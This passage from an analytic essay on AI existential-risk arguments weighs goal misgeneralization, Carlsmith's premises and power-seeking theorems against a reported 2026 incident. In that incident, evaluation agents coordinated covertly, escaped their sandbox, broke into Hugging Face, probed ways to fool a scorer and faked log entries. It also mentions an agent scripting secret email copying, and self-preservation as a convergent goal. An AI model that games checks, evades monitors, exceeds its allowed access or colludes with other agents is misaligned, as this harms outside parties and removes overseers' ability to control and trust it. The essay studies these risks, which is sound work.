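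*Chain-of-thought monitoring* is a partial substitute for judging a system by its behaviour. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it and raise an alarm. This can distinguish two systems that act alike for different reasons, which a behavioural score cannot do. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. In a statement the same month, it accepted that monitoring can get harder as systems become more capable. If so, developers may become less able to see a system's reasons at about the time when its behaviour in tests stops being good evidence.

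### Correction after release

Another objection to premise (4) is that it treats release as the end of training. Developers keep training many systems after release, and each failure can become a training example. A misgeneralized goal could then be fixed the way a software bug is.

Continued training corrects most errors in present-day products. It fails when an error does permanent damage before the correction comes, or when the people supplying the corrections can't see the error. In Tree Gridworld, for example, the agent kept learning throughout but had already cut down every tree. Continued training can also make things worse. One OpenAI training run reinforced an increasingly elaborate kind of cheating, which the company discovered only when it reviewed the records after an attack on another firm.

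### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

That attack is the best evidence so far on Garfinkel's prediction. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an *agent* (a copy of a model that works through a task by itself with software tools) has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work alone, without internet access.

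OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server, then a way onto the internet, and from there broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

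Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

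Within hours, the agents had a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had used a shortcut. So hundreds of them tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, and less to steal answers. According to OpenAI, its own version of the scorer never made that check, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score.

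Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined it.

They also practised deception. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small faked entries, apparently as trials. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. They did not try to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read that too. This is fairly close to the clumsy deception that Garfinkel expected to see first.

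But Wijk and colleagues can't be sure that they found everything. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they spent about \$400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have caught any.

### Whether anyone saw the failures early

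There were many warning signs. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during a training run. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out the shared server. The security team closed one hole, rebuilt the server and let the evaluations go on, because the people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

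Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had come back and gained control of part of its research computers. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), the first agents had passed their work on to two further generations, which went undetected for weeks.

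OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That may well be true, since the agents' reasoning was so open. But the company improved its monitors with hindsight, and a monitor that would catch last summer's incident may still miss a different one.

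Other failures took longer to come out. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported breaches in evaluations that went back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, OpenAI published six more incidents under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. The company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*.

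The prediction that small failures would come first, and in large numbers, has held up well. The strongest form of premise (4), in which the first visible error is also the last, doesn't describe 2026. The prediction that developers would notice the small failures did much worse. Garfinkel seems to have imagined a failure happening in front of an engineer, like a robot ripping up a couch. These failures happened over several days among tens of thousands of agents running at once, and the people who saw the first signs lacked the power to stop the tests.

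### Whether developers stopped

The security team's repairs in early July are a case of ploughing ahead, though mostly through ignorance. After the attack became public, companies did stop some of their work:

| When (2026) | What stopped | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July (announced in August) | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
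| Until late August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Began on 28 August |
| By late August | Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | The pause in training lasted several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

In its August statement, OpenAI said it had used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date for the largest run, two days after OpenAI published its account of the attack. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

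OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. It announced the pause just after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on US government websites during the summer. The company promised to resume only with additional safeguards and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

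OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its improved test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in common software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, escaped, reached the internet and communicated across barriers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that none of the escape routes was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed training after an 11-day pause.

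METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile run a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups hadn't verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

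OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for Garfinkel's view than any of the pauses. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI saw the failure before release and gave up the product because of it.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate but kept testing advanced models, and that an internal investigation acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (volny.centrum.cz, 2026), a Czech news article, reports both the suit and OpenAI's response. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects that the suit singles out one company for risks the whole field faces.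 No court has decided the case.

These pauses were real but short, and they came after the damage. Most of the known repairs are to containment (stronger barriers, more monitoring, faster alarms). They help whatever the agents' goals are, but they don't change those goals. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also describes planned changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and the auditing of finished models. For example, the company is rewarding agents for recognizing an impossible task and stopping, and training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. This amounts to adding more varied situations to training, which helps most with situations that somebody has thought of.

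It is unclear how long developers have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If his forecast is even roughly right, a delay of several months in discovering an incident would use up much of the time available to fix the problem.

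### Whether these were failures of goals

In the July attack, the agents could reach Hugging Face only because their environment was not properly sealed. That security failure explains how they got out, but not why hundreds of them went looking for a way out. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

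Part of the cause was a faulty reward. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common and that training had reinforced it. An agent that earns reward by probing its test environment will probably probe it more, and correct scores might have prevented the cheating from being reinforced.

The message board looks more like goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a shared task with a tool for collaborating, and it believes that the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from this training. If so, agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated with great skill because cooperation had been right in training. By Shah and colleagues' test, the agents were also capable of what OpenAI wanted, because a few read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. However,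 the same forbidden communication had already appeared in training and become more frequent there, so rewards may have encouraged it directly.

The agents' goal is hard to identify. "Get a high score" fits most of what they did, including the deception. But Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own task, or ruined it, to run an experiment that could help only other agents. Some agents also adopted goals from others. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's computers, then dropped its doubts when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Most of the agents were copies of a single model, so the difference between those that joined and those that refused came mainly from their tasks and what they had read. A fixed final goal, like the paperclip maximizer's, would not depend so much on the other agents around it.

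The attack doesn't fit the treacherous turn either. These agents knew they were in a test, and this made them behave worse because they were trying to beat the scorer. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during these exercises could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The model was therefore more dangerous in testing than in the public setup. This is reassuring about the product, but a safeguard that consists partly of instructions depends on nobody running the model without them.

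The smaller incidents are more ambiguous still. In one, agents collected information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public, then posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. They may have misunderstood the limits of their task rather than pursued a rival goal. In a more sinister incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent that had lost its working memory wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour may stem from training the model to resist *prompt injection* (hidden instructions that an attacker plants in the material a model reads). OpenAI says it is uncertain, but if the explanation is right, training for a good purpose had an unintended effect in a situation that nobody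 had in mind.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover how the July behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour or it emerged suddenly. OpenAI could help settle this by training the research model again, once with the cheating scored as failure and once without the shared tasks, and giving both versions the same impossible exercises in an environment that is actually sealed. If correct scores remove the behaviour, the cause was mainly misspecification. If the behaviour persists under correct scores but disappears without the shared tasks, the agents had learned to cooperate and had misgeneralized that.

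## What it takes to get from a wrong goal to catastrophe

A CoinRun character that runs past its coin scores nothing and harms nobody. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did do harm, but they were mostly looking for clues about a scorer. Premise (3) is about something much bigger. It holds that most incomplete goals, pursued well enough, call for taking resources and resisting shutdown. For a goal that came out of training to lead there, several more things have to be true:

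- The system pursues the same goal across many kinds of situation, including new ones.
- The goal concerns results that are far off in time or large in scale, so that more power keeps being useful.
- The system plans, choosing its actions for their consequences.
- Gaining power is worth the cost and risk by the system's own standards, and the system is able to gain it.

The CoinRun character meets the first condition within its own game, but no one has shown that it meets any of the others. Planning alone isn't enough either. A chess program plans very well, but its goal ends with the game, so money and a longer life wouldn't help it achieve that goal.

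### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put conditions like these into a complete argument. He considers systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and the model is accurate about what they could do with power over people. He then argues that, by 2070:

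1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (he suggests more than \$1 trillion of damage in total).
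5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is the product of six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith put it at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called the first figure subjective and highly unstable. It is unstable because small changes in the six probabilities compound. If all six were equal, raising each from about 61% to about 68% would double the product from 5% to 10%.

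Goal misgeneralization enters at the third premise. Carlsmith gives two main reasons why controlling a system's objectives is hard, which amount to misspecification and goal misgeneralization. He illustrates the second with a maze example much like the one with red doors, and with simulated creatures that evolved to hide from predators in trees. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave. (Carlsmith took the creature example from a book and says he hadn't checked the original experiments.) He says how often such problems occur is an open empirical question.

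So the third premise could be true because of faulty rewards even if goal misgeneralization is rare. It could also be false even if goal misgeneralization is common, because the goals that come out of training might seldom lead a system to seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system meant to supply electricity to two towns that, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one during certain storms. That is harmful, but humanity's future isn't at stake unless the system also, say, breaks into other computers to improve its calculations or resists attempts to take it off the grid.

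### From useful to pursued

Carlsmith expects such behaviour by default from systems that plan in pursuit of a wrong objective, because power is useful for almost any objective. This is instrumental convergence again, and the objection to it is that it leaves out a step. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved.
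- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want total control over humanity, and most find the idea unappealing. The case for catastrophe depends on the last of the three claims, but Bostrom asserts only the first two in his definition.

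Carlsmith answers the point about people by arguing that how much power they seek depends on how easily they can get it. Most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too low, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable system might find a great deal of power as easy to get as that cheque.

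This answer is good only if people refrain from robbery because it is hard, rather than because they have scruples. Someone who cares about not robbing people won't start just because robbery has become easy. So the restated argument also has to show that a system with a misgeneralized goal would lack scruples. It might have them, because training rewards a system for many things at once, and learning one of them wrongly doesn't erase the rest.

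Thorstad argues in his 2026 paper that language models have something like scruples. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He adds that any current model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. But a system that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it, as agents did in the July attack.

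Carlsmith also considers whether training could teach a system with a wrong goal never to consider plans for seeking power, much as most people rarely consider murder. He doubts that this would be stable, because the system's own model of the world would imply that such plans work, and its planning would have to ignore that every time. People can ignore murder partly because it would hardly ever get them what they want, and he expects them to consider it more where it often would. Still, training presumably selects strongly against power-seeking that trainers can see, and Carlsmith says this part of his case is one where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

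### What the theorems prove

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. The best-known result is by Alex Turner and colleagues, from 2021. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent can collect starting from state $s$ when the reward function is $R$ and later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$, then the power of state $s$ is

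$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The average is over reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

A simplified example shows why such an agent would tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose it can either shut down, which is one final state, or carry on and end up in any one of 99 others. If we rank the 100 states by value in every possible order, shutdown comes first in 1% of the rankings, so in the other 99% the agent does better by carrying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to all the states another does, up to relabelling, and to others as well, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

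Thorstad shows how much this result depends on how the states are divided. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. With 1,000 Dreamland states and 99 others, the best state is in Dreamland in 91% of the orderings of the states, so by the same theorem most agents would choose to go there. If a clever agent would instead see all the Dreamland states as much the same, then the number of states isn't a good guide to its behaviour. Belrose and Pope made the same objection to the principle of indifference.

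Thorstad's more basic objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, say, and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options wouldn't make him more likely to choose one. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training, so it can't show which rearrangements training might produce. Thorstad is in effect applying Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows to their proof.

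An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, concerns an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe. Suppose the best and worst states of one region differ in value to the agent by at most $c$. If the agent can gain more than $c$ by taking that region's resources and using them elsewhere, then no best plan leaves the region alone. People who live there would be at risk if the agent cared little about them. Thorstad replies that in this model the designers set how much the agent cares about each region, so they could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This reply works well against the classic argument but less well against the restated one, because nobody sets how much a trained system cares about each region. But the theorem gives no reason to think training would make the system care little about the human region.

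Later proofs drop some of the assumptions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that one extends Turner's result to agents that don't act optimally, and that another concludes that agents which learn a goal in training are also likely to seek power. Thorstad replies that most of these papers build on the same model, so many of his objections should apply to them too.

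The most careful defence of the idea is also the most modest. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes only that an agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function, which may rank outcomes in any way at all. At each point $t$ in a tree of choices and chance events, the agent can choose from a set $\mathcal{L}(t)$ of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. The value of being at $t$ is the value of the best lottery available there:

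$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l)$$

If the set of lotteries available at $t$, $\mathcal{L}(t)$, contains every lottery available at another point $t'$, then $u(t) \ge u(t')$ whatever the agent wants. In that sense more power is never worse. But two sets of options often overlap without either containing the other. A system choosing between a fortune and a government's trust would get more of one kind of power and less of another, and which is better depends on its goals. Tarsney concludes that we often can't use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will do unless we already know something substantial about its final goals.

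He finds that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In the extreme case, an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's utility function. Agents with a good chance of such power are also the kind people worry about, so the finding partly answers Thorstad.

It doesn't answer his point about scruples, though. Tarsney's outcomes can include how the agent got there, and an agent that has overthrown everyone can no longer bring about the outcome in which it overthrew nobody. If it cares about that, seizing power has closed off the option it most wanted. Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves because it's unclear how hard it will be to train away unwanted tendencies.

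### Power-seeking that comes from training

These theorems are about possible goals. Ngo proposed in 2021 that we ask about training instead. In his version, a wide range of the environments people might use to train a general AI would lead it to pursue certain convergent goals, such as self-preservation. The system might learn some other final goal and work out that staying in operation serves it, as in Bostrom's version. Or training might instil self-preservation as a final goal, because systems that have it earn more reward. The system would then pursue survival without having to work out that it is useful, just as people can fear heights without knowing about evolution.

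In a small way, the agent that collected keys it couldn't use was treating a means as an end. Carlsmith describes a case where pursuing the means stayed useful. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying unseen, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place, including ramps useful only to the seekers.

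Ngo predicted that systems trained on a sufficiently difficult objective in sufficiently rich environments would come to want survival, resources, knowledge and power for their own sake. He also set limits to this:

- Training environments differ from the real world. A system that can't improve itself in training won't learn to value self-improvement as an end, though it might later work out that it would be useful.
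- Learning algorithms improve a system in small steps, so they are unlikely to stumble on complicated strategies such as tampering with the reward. A system would have to think of those for itself.
- Future systems may get much of their feedback from other AI systems, which makes it harder to say what their training will be like.

This version of premise (3) fits the restated argument much better than a count of possible goals does, because it is about what training rewards. It also means that whether the premise holds depends on how a system is trained. A game character that dies early collects no more coins, so training teaches it to stay alive, but a language model that answers a question and stops loses no reward by stopping. If trainers penalize a system whenever they see it take more than it needs, training works against power-seeking. OpenAI was not trying to discourage its hide-and-seek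 agents from seizing ramps, so that experiment doesn't show what happens when trainers do.

### Broad and bounded goals

A system that seeks resources only until it finishes a short task isn't much of a danger. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. Their main reason to expect such goals is that people already have them. Humans evolved to seek approval from those around them, but many also seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations when they can. A trained system might broaden its goals in the same way, and these could include any of the misaligned goals that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect training to produce.

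The obvious reply is that people's goals are often bounded too. In the exchange about the loaded die, Ngo said that he could have the goal of putting a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe, and could easily imagine an AI system with such a goal. He said that nobody knows how to build a particular bounded goal into a machine, but that the same is true of a simple utility function.

Kokotajlo replied with a thought experiment. You wake up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet. The aliens are much slower and stupider than you, and they order you to put a berry on a plate. You notice that you could easily kill them, take over their computers and rescue your friends on Earth. Would you just put the berry on the plate?

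Probably not, but that's because you already care about many things besides berries. The story describes someone with broad goals who has been given a small task. It gives no reason to expect a trained system to have broad goals, and Ngo objected that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The story does show how much a bounded goal would have to rule out. If even one of a system's goals is broad, giving it modest tasks won't make it safe.

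How far ahead a system's goals reach depends partly on what people pay for. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so there may be little demand for systems that care about the distant future. Carlsmith expects demand for systems that run factories, companies and long scientific projects, and he thinks training on tasks with many steps will tend to produce longer-term goals. He adds that short-sightedness may be easier to instil and check for than most traits. Grace's point seems stronger if we distinguish how long a task takes from how far ahead a goal reaches. A system can work for a month on a bridge design and be indifferent to everything that happens after it hands the design in. But if the reward comes only at the end of the month, a system that cares about what happens afterward will get the same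 reward for the same work, so training can't distinguish the two.

Grace also doubts that useful systems need to pursue goals very consistently. She imagines a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, each a movement triggered by a particular situation. It reliably produces a tidy house, but it doesn't look for new ways to get one. A thermostat that tried to keep your room at 68 degrees by every available means might end up building a mining empire, and nobody would buy one with even a slight tendency to do that. Employers mostly prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. So the market may favour systems that are only moderately goal-directed, though Grace thinks it would still favour more goal-directedness than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on others.

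### Whether the power is there to take

A system with a broad goal and no scruples about its methods still has to be able to gain power before it can cause a catastrophe. Grace argues that humans don't owe their power to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. A system somewhat cleverer than any one person shouldn't be able to out-invent a whole society, and it may lack the money, legal rights or trusted position through which people gain influence.

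This is a strong objection to stories in which a single machine, slightly smarter than us, takes over in a week, but it is weaker against large numbers of copies. The agents in the July attack shared what they had learned with one another, which is closer to how a society gets things done. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity already knows. Her argument implies that people have more time and more ways to withhold power, but not that they have a permanent advantage.

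### How bad is a near miss?

The discussion so far has left open how wrong the goal is. The classic argument held that even a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous. Yudkowsky argued this on the grounds that human value is fragile. A goal that left out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, might be best satisfied by a single pleasant moment repeated forever.

Grace objects that this shows what happens if one component goes to zero, which isn't the kind of mistake that machine learning makes. Faces are "fragile" in the same way, since a face without a nose looks terrible, but a network that has learned from many photographs of faces hardly ever leaves out the nose. A programmer writing down human values from memory might leave out something important, as a child does when drawing a face from memory. People's values also differ, and perhaps each of us could come to different values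 after long reflection. If an AI system's values fell within that range, she sees no reason to expect a worse future than one in which other people were in charge. She can't think of a utility function very close to a human one that a system might plausibly learn and that would still be a disaster.

An invented example shows what she gets right and what she may have missed. People care about two things, and a system divides a fixed stock of resources between them, in shares $x$ and $y$. People value the result at $\sqrt{xy}$, so an even split is best.

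| What the system maximizes | Share it gives to the first thing | Value to people, as a share of the best possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x^{0.5}y^{0.5}$ (correct) | 50% | 100% |
| $x^{0.55}y^{0.45}$ | 55% | 99.5% |
| $x^{0.9}y^{0.1}$ | 90% | 60% |
| $x$ | 100% | 0% |
| $0.55x + 0.45y$ | 100% | 0% |

Getting the weights slightly wrong loses almost no value, and multiplying the resources by a million doesn't change the percentages. Leaving something out is a disaster, as Yudkowsky said. The last row has the same weights as the second, but the system doesn't value the first thing any less as it gets more of it, so a slight preference is enough to send everything there. Near an even split, these two goals rank small changes in almost the same way, so training in ordinary circumstances, where nobody can send everything to one place, might not reveal which one the system has.

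Thorstad describes a similar fault, which he calls "rapid swamping", where an AI system values something so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity. He offers it as one candidate for the severe fault that the argument for catastrophe needs. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, he says, but nobody need worry about it. He sees no existing case of goal misgeneralization that comes close to rapid swamping, and he expects such faults to become rarer as systems train in more varied environments. The table suggests that a system could have this fault without looking very different from a good one in training, but it doesn't show that such goals are common.

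Strong optimization can also make rare errors matter. Suppose a learned goal ranks plans correctly except for one in a million, which is terrible but ranked above all the good ones. A system that considers 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. A system that considers 10 million will almost certainly find one and choose it. Grace's faces don't test this, because a program that generates typical faces isn't searching for the image that scores highest on its learned criteria for a face, and that image might not look like a face.

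### An error in the reward and an error in the goal

What counts as a small error also depends on whether the error is in the reward or in the goal inside the network. Ngo pointed out in 2021 that we can at least define the size of an error in a reward, as the difference between the reward people gave and the one they would have given if fully informed. We have no such measure for goals inside a neural network. He thought it unlikely that a slight change to the network of a fully aligned system would make it catastrophic, but a slight change to the network may not be a slight change to the goal.

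An error in the ratings used for training has different effects depending on whether the system learns to pursue high ratings. Suppose supervisors give a little too much credit to answers that sound confident. On its own, this error produces an adviser that sounds a little too confident but needn't ever plan to raise its ratings. If the system instead learns to pursue high ratings and plans to get them, it has a reason to influence the people who give them, and the more capable it is, the more ways of doing so it will find. The classic argument has always been about this case, because the system it describes pursues the stated goal directly.

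Some evidence suggests that small errors grow in the first case as well. Hadshar cites experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents, trained on a misspecified reward, departed further from the designers' intentions than less capable ones did. Sometimes the change was sudden, which would make it hard to predict. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on goals that a system learned from a correct reward and then optimized on its own, so for near misses of that kind, the restated argument still relies on examples like the ones above.

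### The evidence in 2023 and since

Hadshar's review is a useful baseline, because it went through the evidence shortly before AI agents came into wide use. It draws on the literature, a database of examples, and interviews with six researchers, all of whom work on existential risk from AI. She didn't interview any sceptics. She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", and it varied a good deal between the steps of the argument:

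- Evidence that systems exploit mistakes in their objectives was strong, with more than 70 examples in one collection, though none was catastrophic.
- Evidence for goal misgeneralization was more speculative. The examples were few, open to interpretation and harmless, and all of them came from demonstrations.
- For power-seeking, she found the theoretical case relatively strong and the examples weak. Some agents had sought power in toy environments, and language models had said they wanted it, but she knew of no convincing case in the real world.

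One researcher Hadshar interviewed said that nobody had yet seen a system generalize wrongly at a high level of abstraction, as in the story of a machine that takes over the world to fetch the coffee, because no system could reason at that level. Hadshar herself suspected that a system with really wrong goals might not work at all, in which case nobody would deploy it.

The evidence for power-seeking has changed most. Carlsmith lists ways AI systems might seek power, including breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, gaining unauthorized channels of influence and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. OpenAI's agents did all of these in July 2026, outside any toy environment, and harmed another company in the process. They sought access to score well in an exercise, so this is evidence that capable systems seek some power for narrow goals, but not that they have broad goals.

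The evidence for goal misgeneralization has improved less. Emergent misalignment is more abstract than anything a mouse learns in a maze, but most of it came from training on bad answers. Hadshar could cite only how systems behaved. Researchers have since linked emergent misalignment to features inside the models, but none of those features is clearly a goal. There is still no public case of a system that learned a far-reaching goal from correct rewards and then sought power to achieve it.

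The theoretical case for power-seeking looks weaker than it did in 2023. Hadshar counted the formal proofs among the better reasons to expect power-seeking, but she wrote before Thorstad and Tarsney had examined what the proofs show. A reader then could reasonably have trusted the proofs and wondered where the examples were. Systems have since taken power that nobody gave them, but the proofs do little to explain these cases because they leave out the training that produced the systems.
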